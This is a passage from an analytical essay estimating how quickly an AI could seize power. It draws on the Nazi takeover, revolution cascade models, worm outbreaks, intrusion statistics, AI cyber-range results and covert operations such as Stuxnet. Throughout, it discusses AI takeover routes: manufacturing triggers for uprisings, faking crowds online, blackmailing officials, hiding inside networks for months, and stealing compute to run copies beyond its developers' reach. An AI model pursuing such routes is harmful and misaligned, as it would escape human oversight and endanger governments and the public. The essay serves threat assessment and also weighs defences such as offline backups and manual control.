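The Nazi takeover of Germany was much faster. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. After an arson attack on the parliament building on 27 February, he obtained a decree suspending civil liberties. On 23 March, 52 days after his appointment, parliament voted 444 to 94 to let him make laws without it. The Communist deputies were by then under arrest or in hiding. By mid-July his party was the only legal one. When President Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, Hitler took over his powers and soldiers swore an oath to him personally.

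Execution therefore took less than two months and consolidation another 16. Preparation had taken more than a decade, including a failed coup in 1923. Germany was unusually easy to capture by then, because its governments had ruled largely by emergency decree since 1930. Hitler also had hundreds of thousands of paramilitaries on the streets.

An AI advising an elected leader could draft laws and plan appointments in minutes, but it couldn't bring forward an election or make a judge retire. The dates of those events largely determined how long the takeovers in Hungary and El Salvador took. An emergency can remove the wait, as the Reichstag fire did in Germany.

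### Starting a cascade on demand

Kuran concludes that revolutions will keep surprising the world because people hide the information needed to predict them. An AI that could read millions of private messages might see much of what they hide, such as officers mocking the president to their wives, or families in three cities starting to discuss the same grievance.

Communist governments tried to collect this kind of information too. East Germany's secret police opened mail and ran well over 100,000 informers, and a youth research institute in Leipzig surveyed young people's political attitudes. Czechoslovakia's government published a bulletin on public opinion with a warning to pollsters not to show it even to their friends. None of this enabled the leaders to foresee what happened in 1989. An AI could read far more and analyse it faster, but people would write less if they knew someone was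 reading.

A more basic problem is that a message can reveal what someone thinks without revealing their threshold. A nurse may write that she hates the government without knowing whether she would march with 5,000 others, because that depends on whether the police shoot and whether her sister goes. An AI could learn more from behaviour. In Leipzig, it could have seen who stayed away when the crowd was 10,000 but came when it was 70,000, so it would probably have forecast the tenth Monday much better than the first.

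Even this might not be enough, because in Granovetter's model of crowds a mistake about one person in a hundred changed the result completely. Such mistakes matter less in Macy and Evtushenko's version, especially in large groups. So it seems quite possible that an AI could tell which countries are close to an uprising, though predicting the week is harder.

An AI might not need to predict the week an uprising would start if it could keep producing possible triggers, such as leaked recordings or rumours of a massacre. If each trigger had an independent 2 percent chance of starting an uprising, fifty of them would have a 64 percent chance of starting at least one. But the chances aren't independent, because all fifty would fail in a country where few people privately want change. Each failure would also give the police something to investigate. It also isn't obvious beforehand which events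 will start an uprising. Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* describes how the Tunisian vegetable seller Mohamed Bouazizi started revolts across the Arab world by setting himself on fire in December 2010. Another Tunisian street vendor had burned himself to death nine months earlier, and the government survived.

*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse? (2019)* describes computer simulations of Kuran's theory meant to explain why such cascades are possible but rare. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, asks whether a small group can deliberately start one by using violence to convince the public that many others oppose the government. In his mathematical model, the same society can settle into a pattern where the violence may lead to a revolution, or into one where no revolution will happen whatever the group does.

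An AI that controlled what people saw online could also exaggerate the opposition's size by showing everyone a crowd that didn't exist. In Kuran's most fragile country, it would only have to convince them that a fifth of the population was against the government. But if it promised 100,000 people and 10,000 turned up, Lohmann's theory implies that the real crowd would look like a failure. The AI would do best to exaggerate just enough to bring people out, which again requires it to know their thresholds.

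Starting an uprising also doesn't put the AI in charge. In Bangladesh, power passed to Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel laureate whom the student leaders had asked for. Nepal's protesters discussed possible leaders on Discord, a chat platform, in a group with more than 100,000 members. Their favourite, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, received fewer than 10,000 votes in the group's online poll. She became interim prime minister on 12 September, three days after the government fell, following talks with the president and the army. An AI with 10,000 fake accounts in the group could have swung that poll, but the army would still have had to accept its candidate.

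Romania's plotters avoided the problem of timing by waiting for a revolt they hadn't started. An AI could do the same in dozens of countries at once, with its preferred successors already known to the generals. It would have to accept whichever country revolted first, and it might wait for years.

Preventing a cascade is probably easier than causing one. An AI that already advised a government could search private messages for the few people most likely to act first, and the police could arrest them before anyone else saw them protest. In Granovetter's example, the police would need to arrest only the person who was going to break the window.

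## Measured speed of computer worms and intrusions

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. It can spread without waiting for human decisions, whereas an uprising grows only as people notice what others are doing and decide that joining is worth the risk. The fastest worm outbreak on record spread around the world in about ten minutes. If an AI could take power that quickly, no cabinet would have time to meet. But these records measure how quickly attackers get into machines, and most victims kept control of their own affairs afterwards.

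### Sixteen doublings

The usual equation for a worm's growth is the same one that describes a simple epidemic:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number the worm can infect, t is time, and dI/dt is the rate of new infections. β is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when nearly every target is uninfected. The part in brackets is the share of targets the worm hasn't reached yet. It starts close to 1, and while it stays there the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β units of time. When half the targets have the worm, each copy spreads half as fast, because half of its attempts hit machines that already have it.

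The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 machines. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. This makes β about 0.08 per second, so each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. At that rate, growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. The equation, which includes the slowdown near the end, gives 2.7 minutes to infect 90 percent of the targets.

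The real worm took about ten minutes to reach 90 percent. Its copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks they were spreading through.

Things that double more slowly need the same number of doublings:

| What spreads | Doubling time | From 1 to 75,000 | From 1 to 75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, at its early rate | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Code Red, a worm of 2001 | 37 minutes | 10 hours | 16 hours |
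| An epidemic | 3 days | 49 days | 78 days |
| A political movement | 1 month | 16 months | 26 months |

(The last two doubling times are illustrations. At the eight-day doubling of the Leipzig demonstrations, 75,000 would take a little over four months.)

Reaching a thousand times more targets takes only ten more doublings, so the number of targets matters much less than the doubling time. The table also leaves out any effort to slow the spread. That is reasonable over 2.3 minutes but quite unreasonable over 16 months, when a government can arrest a movement's organizers or give in to its demands.

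### Four outbreaks and a prediction

Code Red infected more than 359,000 web servers on 19 July 2001, most of them over a 12-hour period, according to Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003). In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the growth equation to this outbreak and got a β of 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues give 37 minutes. Growing from one server to 359,000 takes seven hours at the first rate and eleven at the second, so the equation roughly matches the observed spread at either rate.

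The worm switched itself off at midnight and came back on 1 August, this time with a β of only 0.7. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. The repairs also helped owners who had not repaired their servers, because a worm with fewer targets takes longer to find the next one.

In the same paper they predicted worms that would infect most of their targets in a few minutes to perhaps an hour, and a faster kind that would need only tens of seconds. Slammer arrived about five months later. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004), some of the same researchers concluded that their fastest prediction had been far too slow. In their simulation, a worm reached 95 percent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. Nobody is known to have released such a worm. The simulation also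 assumed that the attacker had already located all million machines, so the 510 milliseconds doesn't include the time needed to find them.

Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, even though it was a Saturday, but by then the worm had already infected almost every computer it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. Defenders had a better opportunity before the outbreak, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier.

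In 2017, owners again failed to install a repair that had been available for months, and the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of machines within days, disrupting Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). WannaCry could have done much more damage, but a security researcher, partly by luck, halted most of its spread on the first day. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, struck Ukraine that June, spread to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

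None of these worms put anyone in power. Slammer was programmed only to spread, but it still led to cancelled flights and cash machine outages. NotPetya did enormous harm to Ukrainian ministries and banks, but they remained subject to the Ukrainian government.

### Minutes to move, months to stay

In most attacks, a person or small group, rather than a worm, gets into one machine, looks around and moves on to others. Breakout time is the time between the first access and the move to a second system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers were moving data out of the network within four minutes.

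These figures come from CrowdStrike's own cases, and the company sells protection against fast intruders. They also exclude attackers nobody noticed. Still, 29 minutes is about 40 percent less than the previous year's figure, and a change in counting method alone would have to be large to produce that drop.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, from an intruder's arrival to its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11. For espionage it was 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, and because many organizations delete their activity logs after 90 days, the victims could no longer find out how the intruders had got in.

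| Measure, 2025 | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout, criminal intrusions | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Median dwell time, all intrusions | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Median dwell time, espionage | 122 days | Kutscher |
| Longest-staying intruders | Nearly 400 days | Kutscher |

Dwell time measures how long an intruder goes unnoticed, so it can't confirm the 29-minute figure for reaching a second machine. It does show that intrusions haven't become shorter as intruders have become faster. An intruder who reaches a second machine in half an hour and goes unnoticed for two weeks has almost the full two weeks to work. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to a group of attackers who hide in equipment that security software seldom watches, so the rise isn't proof that defenders got worse. A short dwell time can also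 be bad news, because dwell time ends when a ransomware gang (criminals who lock up files and demand payment) sends its demand.

The two companies disagree about AI's role. CrowdStrike says AI has sped up attacks. Mandiant also sees attackers using it, but Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and blames most of them on ordinary human and organizational failures. His view seems better supported for that year. By his figures, the time criminals take to hand a victim over from the group that breaks in to the group that does the damage fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds, mainly because the groups now arrange the transfer in advance.

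These records suggest that an AI trying to seize power by cyberattack would spend weeks to about a year preparing while already inside the target networks. The open attack could then be very short.

### AI attackers in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far an AI gets in attacking them without human help. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

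That network was small and weakly defended, and the model began with a foothold inside it. Nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model.

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, as METR does for software tasks, but at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models exceeded that trend as well. The estimate is based on only a few long tasks, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

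AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. It expected that no public model would get through for the rest of 2026. In December it announced that two of OpenAI's models had done so in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time |
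|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This is a better guide to its speed than the five hours reported in several headlines. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that this was its fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes.

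GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison described in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it failed Zero Energy every time. Its successor, released about two months later, succeeded in every run it was able to finish. A defender who judged the danger in September by what the July model could do would have badly underestimated it.

The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended, but no passwords, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. One Windows protection was off, and there was no security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according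 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

How much the missing security team matters depends on how fast it would have reacted. The NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, but Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the agency warned detection helps only if defenders react in time. A team that reads its alerts overnight might stop a 15-hour attack, but one that takes 14 days to find an intruder, the median in Mandiant's data, would be about two weeks too late.

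An AI could also attack many networks at once. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a thousand runs at that price would cost about $168,000. With enough computing power, they could all take place on the same day. Real networks differ from each other and from the simulation, and many runs would presumably fail or get noticed, but the attacker wouldn't need all of them to work.

### Attacks on real organizations

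In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, often sending several requests a second, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

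Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The requests came in fractions of a second, but the attackers still had to wait for human approval. This account comes from Anthropic, which published too little technical detail for outsiders to check it.

More cases followed in 2026. In July, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test that went wrong. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. None of the three institutions lost control of its decisions. Engadget reports, however, that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days.

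### A worm that reasons

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues built a worm that contained an AI model and released it in a sealed laboratory network of 33 machines, each with at least one deliberate weakness. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines.

The AI worm spread very slowly for a worm. Slammer, at its early rate, would have gone from one machine to 20 in about 37 seconds. Slammer sent the same attack to every target without waiting for a reply, whereas the AI worm had to study each machine and write an attack for it. More than half of the AI worm's attempts to take over a machine failed, mostly because of mistakes in its code.

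The AI worm, however, got into servers, office computers and small connected devices through many different weaknesses, and when one copy failed, another could try again. Slammer depended on a single flaw, so repairing that flaw protected a machine from it permanently. The AI worm also exploited flaws published after its model's training ended, and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines that had them. Owners who need weeks to install a repair would be too slow to keep it out.

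Anyone can download the model, and the worm could run it on the machines it captured, so no AI company could have cut off the worm's access to it.

How fast such a worm would spread outside the laboratory depends on whether its growth is linear or exponential. In the experiment, the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly and then levelled off. At an average of 20.4 machines a week, the worm would take about 70 years to infect 75,000. But growing from one infected machine to about 21 in a week is also equivalent to doubling every 38 hours, and at that rate it would reach 75,000 in 26 days. The network had only 33 machines and the worm soon ran out of easy targets, so the experiment can't show which estimate is closer.

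Some of the conditions behind both calculations made it easier for the worm to spread. Nobody defended the network, and most real machines have fewer obvious weaknesses. Only some machines have chips powerful enough to run the model, but in the main runs the copies shared a pool of such chips, which Guan and colleagues say may have made the spread look faster. On the other hand, they used a small model from 2025 and left out anything that would have helped the worm hide. Better models write code with fewer mistakes, and the NCSC expects models that anyone can download to match the Zero Energy result during 2027.

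So the reasoning worm belongs somewhere between Slammer and the epidemic in the table. Defenders would have days instead of minutes to respond, but they would have to find and remove every copy, whereas with Slammer they only had to block one kind of traffic.

### From access to power

An AI that gained administrator rights over a ministry's entire network could read everything, change records and lock out the staff. But the minister could still telephone the police, who would still take orders from the government. To turn its access into power, the AI would have to make people's decisions depend on those machines, and keep people dependent even after they knew the AI controlled them.

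Backups are the first obstacle. NotPetya wrecked most of the computer systems of Maersk, a shipping company that handles a large share of the world's container traffic. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while its staff took bookings by hand. It was lucky, because the only surviving copy of one essential set of data was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Criminals have learned from such recoveries, and Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups too. An AI would probably do the same, and it might destroy the systems of thousands of organizations in the same week. There wouldn't be enough engineers to rebuild them all in ten days, but backups that can't be reached over a network would survive.

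Isolation works in a similar way for machines that are still running. The NCSC advises organizations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and to practise cutting off infected parts while the rest keeps working. Isolating a research archive is much easier than isolating a payment network, which is useful only while it is connected. Isolation can also fail, since covert operators have sabotaged physical equipment on isolated networks, though this took a great deal of preparation.

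The AI also needs many of the machines to keep running. If it runs on captured servers, somebody has to supply electricity, replace broken parts and pay the bills. An attack that takes down the power grid could take the AI down too, much as Slammer's own traffic slowed its spread. The AI could threaten to destroy a payment network unless the government obeyed, but if it carried out the threat, it would have no leverage left. Like U3 in Clymer's story, an AI without robots would still need people, in this case the same people it is trying to coerce.

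Intruders therefore seem to have to choose between staying hidden for months while using their access sparingly and using it openly, which gives defenders a reason to disconnect their systems. Criminals rarely mind being exposed, because they need only one payment. A seizure of power has to last after everyone knows about it, and dwell times are no evidence that an exposed intruder can keep its access.

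Hidden access can still be very useful for the other routes. CrowdStrike attributes a cryptocurrency theft of $1.46 billion to North Korean hackers, and an AI with that much money could hire a lot of people. Reading a cabinet's email for four months might show it which ministers it could blackmail. The AI could also steal enough computing power to run copies of itself where its developers couldn't switch them off. The thefts could happen within days, but learning secrets and getting people to obey would take longer.

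Manual control may be the strongest protection, but people can lose the skills it requires. In March 2019, ransomware hit 22,000 computers at the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, which refused to pay and ran many of its plants by hand for weeks. Some retired workers came back to help because they remembered how to do the job without the computers. A company that had left its plants to AI for twenty years might find no one who knew how to run them by hand.

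## Covert operations with long preparation and short execution

On 23 December 2015, hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 230,000 people. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) traces the attack back to emails the hackers had sent 19 months earlier. Staff restored power within six hours by switching to manual control, which they still knew how to use.

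An AI that hid until it expected to win, as in the takeover scenarios, would prepare for a long time and strike quickly, as some real covert operations have. Those operations give some idea of what takes up the preparation time and how much a quick strike achieves.

| Operation | Preparation time | Execution time | Lasting effect | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment | About 3 to 5 years | About 2 hours per attack, probably repeated over months | Iran went on enriching uranium | Reported: engineers' analysis of the code |
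| Attack on Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | At least 6 months, probably 19 | 6 hours | Grid companies still under restrictions 2 months later | Reported: investigators and Maschmeyer |
| Volt Typhoon, intrusions into US infrastructure | At least 5 years in some networks | No attack reported by February 2024 | Possible access in a future crisis | Official: US agencies |
| Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah, 2024 | About 2 years for the pagers, over 10 for the walkie-talkies | 2 days | Thousands wounded, Hezbollah weakened before a wider offensive | Official: head of Mossad |
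| Ukraine's drone strike on Russian airfields, 2025 | 18 months and 9 days | 1 day | Bombers lost, number disputed | Official: Ukraine's security service |

### Official dates and reconstructed ones

Vasyl Maliuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, told journalists that preparation took one year, six months and nine days, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). David Barnea, the head of Mossad, said the pager operation began in 2022 and the walkie-talkie operation more than a decade ago, according to Naharnet's *Israel spy chief says pager bombs 'turned the tables' on Hezbollah*. Fortune (2024) describes a television interview in which two retired Mossad agents gave similar dates. These figures come from officials and former agents describing their own agencies' successes, and outsiders can't check them.

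No government has officially admitted to Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, found that someone had registered a server for the operation in November 2005. UPI (2013) reports that experts suspect the sabotage was under way between late 2008 and mid-2009, which would mean about three to three and a half years of preparation. Maschmeyer's figure of five years fits the 2010 versions better. Stuxnet showed the plant's operators normal readings during an attack, so it did its damage without any open act that they were bound to notice.

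The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) dates the first break-in at Ukraine's grid to at least six months before the blackout. Hunton, a law firm, summarizes a technical report that likewise described about six months of reconnaissance. Maschmeyer counts preparation from the emails of May 2014. Preparation took about 700 times as long as execution if it began six months before the blackout, and about 2,400 times as long if it began with the emails. The ratio is between 300 and 500 for the pagers and about 550 for the drones.

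A high ratio doesn't make an operation more dangerous. If an AI had prepared the drone strike in two months, the ratio would have dropped to about 60, but Russia would have had much less time to discover the plan.

### What took so long

The hackers in Ukraine spent most of their time learning. They needed about five months to find a way from office computers into the systems that control the grid, and another 14 to learn how to operate those systems. Maschmeyer's figure of 14 months is the gap between two dated events, so it may include weeks when the hackers were waiting or working on something else. An AI could probably shorten both stages a great deal.

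Faster thinking would have helped less with Stuxnet. As far as anyone knows, Iran didn't install the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) at its Natanz plant until 2007, two years after someone registered the server. Even with a perfect plan, the attackers would have had nothing to sabotage in 2006. The early version waited about 30 days for the plant to run steadily before each attack. The plant's network was also probably isolated from the internet, so people had to carry infected files inside. McDonald and colleagues found that later versions used a different method and code base, which suggests that the first method disappointed its makers and that a second team took over. An AI could have done that redesign faster if it could find out what had gone wrong inside the plant.

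Mossad's pager attack depended on Hezbollah buying the pagers. The first 500 reached Lebanon a few weeks before the war in Gaza began in October 2023, and Israel decided to wait. By September 2024 Hezbollah had ten times as many, according to a speech by Mossad chief Barnea reported in Kataeb's *Mossad Chief*. Barnea was responding to former defence minister Yoav Gallant, who thought Israel should have used the pagers earlier in the war. Israel National News quotes Barnea as saying that there were two schools of thought at the meeting that approved the attack, and that both were right at the time. An AI might have invented the front companies and designed the pagers within days, but it couldn't have made Hezbollah buy them faster.

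According to press reports at the time, another reason for the date was that Israel feared Hezbollah had become suspicious. If so, Israel stopped waiting because of the risk of discovery, as happens in the scenarios.

For Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service had to move hardware into Russia. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases fresh video of Operation Spiderweb, teases 'new surprises'*, trucks brought in drones and wooden cabins, workers loaded the drones into the cabins in Chelyabinsk, near an office of Russia's own security service, and the trucks then drove to five regions. Those final drives would have taken days, so most of the 18 months of preparation probably went on designing and building the drones and finding a way to get them across the border. Forces News, citing an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the planners first intended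 to smuggle the drones in through a network of agents but changed their minds. A better planner might have started with the second plan. Only a handful of people knew all the details, which presumably protected the secret but left few people to do the planning, whereas an AI could run many copies of itself to plan an operation without telling anyone else.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, may have finished most of its preparation years ago. CISA (2024), the American cybersecurity agency, reported that the group studied its targets extensively and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The NSA says the group was positioning itself for disruptive attacks in a major crisis. China denies involvement. An AI that thinks faster can study its targets in less time, but it would still have to wait for a crisis unless it started one,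 as U3 does in Clymer's story.

An AI would probably have saved the most time on the Ukrainian grid attack and the least on the pager attack, because faster thinking does less to speed up a plan that depends more on what the victim buys, builds or does next.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer, a security researcher in Zurich, has a theory of why such operations often disappoint. He calls an operation subversive if the attacker secretly exploits weaknesses in a system that somebody else built, such as a ministry or a computer network. A victim who discovers the operation can usually end it by arresting the spy or deleting the virus.

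He judges these operations on three variables. Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect. Intensity combines how badly it harms each target and how many targets it harms. Control covers the attacker's hold over the target system and whether the effects are the intended ones. His "subversive trilemma" is that improving one of the three tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry learns less about the target and makes more mistakes. Hitting more targets means entering more systems, and any of their owners might raise the alarm. Precise effects take longer to prepare and usually require fewer targets.

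He tested this on five Russian cyber operations against Ukraine. He expected the trade-off to be weak there because the two countries' languages are similar, much of Ukraine's industry used Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions.

| Operation | Development time | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted computers four days before a vote | Within 20 hours |
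| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Blackout for 230,000 people | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Blackout in part of Kyiv | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Perhaps 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Data permanently lost |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Damage reversible |

Ukraine called the 2014 election unexpectedly, so the hackers had to rush, and they overlooked the election commission's backups. For the second attack on the power grid, they built software that could have physically damaged equipment, but they entered the wrong network addresses and part of it failed. NotPetya was fast and intense, but its makers lost control of it, and it spread to 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. It also cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5 percent, which makes it the only one of the five operations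 with a measurable effect on the balance of power. The United States responded with sanctions. The same hackers then built BadRabbit from largely the same code, took twice as long, limited its spread and achieved almost nothing.

The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on only five cases from one conflict. The development times are also elapsed times, not measures of effort. By Maschmeyer's dates, the hackers began BadRabbit before they had finished the second grid attack or released NotPetya, so it may have taken a year because they were busy. The 31 months for the second grid attack include the 19 months before the first blackout. Also, 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is odd for the operation he rates as well controlled.

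The theory is also hard to refute, because a failed attack confirms it whether the attacker rushed or took 31 months. He acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction about what happens when an attacker increases speed alone.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that the view that cyber operations have limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, they would be poorly suited to an AI trying to take over a country quickly.

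### Would a more skilled attacker escape?

The trilemma assumes that everything else stays equal, including the attacker's skill, so an AI that was much better than these hackers could beat them on all three measures at once. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to get through a hardened simulated network, though with no defenders watching, while the hackers in Ukraine needed months for a comparable step. A skilled attacker who could rehearse on a copy of the target would probably have found the election commission's backups and the error in the addresses.

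Speed might even help with secrecy. Maschmeyer assumes that a hurried attacker learns less, but an AI that learned as much in two days as people learn in 14 months would give defenders far less time to find it. That part of the trade-off could largely disappear if working so quickly didn't set off alarms.

The risk of being discovered grows with the number of targets. Suppose defenders have a 1 percent chance of noticing each intrusion. An attacker then has a 37 percent chance of getting into 100 networks unnoticed, and a 5 percent chance of getting into 300. An AI that was ten times as stealthy could enter 1,000 networks at the same 37 percent, but it would still have to choose between more targets and less risk. It could limit the harm from a discovery by using different methods in each network, so that finding one intrusion revealed little about the rest. Victims also don't always act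 on what they find. All the Ukrainian grid companies had noticed the intruders months before the blackout and did nothing.

Control depends partly on how people respond, which an AI can't fully learn by studying the software. The hackers in 2015 flooded the companies' telephone lines and wiped computers to delay repairs, but the staff still had their manual switches. An AI could have predicted this by reading the companies' procedures. Predicting what a thousand organizations, their suppliers and the army would do on the same morning would be much harder, and the AI couldn't run a full rehearsal.

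In 2021, Maschmeyer expected AI to help attackers map networks and direct large operations, and to help defenders detect them. He thought the trilemma would probably remain. Attackers have since improved faster than he seems to have expected. I still expect a more capable AI to shift the trade-off, perhaps substantially, but not to eliminate it.

### What the attackers gained

None of these operations gave the attacker power over a country. The 2015 blackout affected less than 1 percent of Ukraine's population, and Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union. The owners of the affected sites were running them more than two months later, although Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016) reports that the sites were still operating under constraints.

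The pager attack achieved the most, and it was part of a war. The explosions killed at least 12 people, including two young children. According to Arab News' *Israel spy chief says pager bombs ‘turned the tables’ on Hezbollah*, Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in an air strike ten days later, then sent in ground troops, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire in late November. CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* also lists the fall of the Assad government in Syria among the effects. Hezbollah's weakness did help, but it was Syrian rebels with an army who overthrew Assad, and Israel didn't end up governing Syria or Lebanon.

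Estimates of the damage from the drone strike vary widely. SSU's *June 1, 2025*, the Ukrainian service's account, claims that 117 drones struck four airfields at once and destroyed 41 aircraft. Stars and Stripes, also citing Ukrainian officials, reports 12 destroyed, so the 41 probably includes damaged planes. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) notes that Russia's defence ministry admitted damage to several. *One Year After “The Web”* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Komersant, claims that the losses were still hampering Russia a year later, but the war continued.

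These results are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the attackers weren't trying to take over anything. Ukraine, for example, wanted to destroy bombers. Maschmeyer's cases are more informative, since Russia did want control over Ukraine's direction. In *A new and better quiet option?* (2023), he distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and concludes that cyber operations can only achieve erosion. A Lawfare review of his later book adds that they are often less effective than the older methods.

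In 2014, Russia took Crimea by surprise within about a month of the Ukrainian government's collapse, using local allies, a hasty referendum and soldiers without insignia. Maschmeyer finds no evidence that hacking contributed. The seizure was hard to reverse because Russian troops stayed there afterwards. An AI could use a covert strike to disable whoever might stop it, but it would then need an equivalent of those troops, or people willing to obey it.

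### Missing cases

The table includes only operations that have been discovered, and one that is still secret might be larger or have lasted longer than any of these. People know about Stuxnet partly because it spread, apparently by accident, far beyond the Natanz plant, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. McDonald and colleagues say that nobody has recovered some other versions of it. Volt Typhoon would also be missing from the table if American agencies hadn't found it.

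Failures are missing for the opposite reason, since neither side may want to publicize a plot that collapsed early. Even the successful drone strike failed in part. Janes' *Activity analysis* found that the planners had targeted five airbases, but the munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way. If the munitions in the first truck had exploded a week earlier, Russia might have searched the other trucks and stopped the operation before any strike, after 18 months of preparation.

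## Lead times of weapons programmes

Ukraine took 18 months to prepare its drone strike, which used a kind of weapon it was already making in large numbers. Governments that wanted biological or chemical weapons usually had to start with research. Their records show how long it took to develop these weapons with money, laboratories and state support.

### What four governments got for their money

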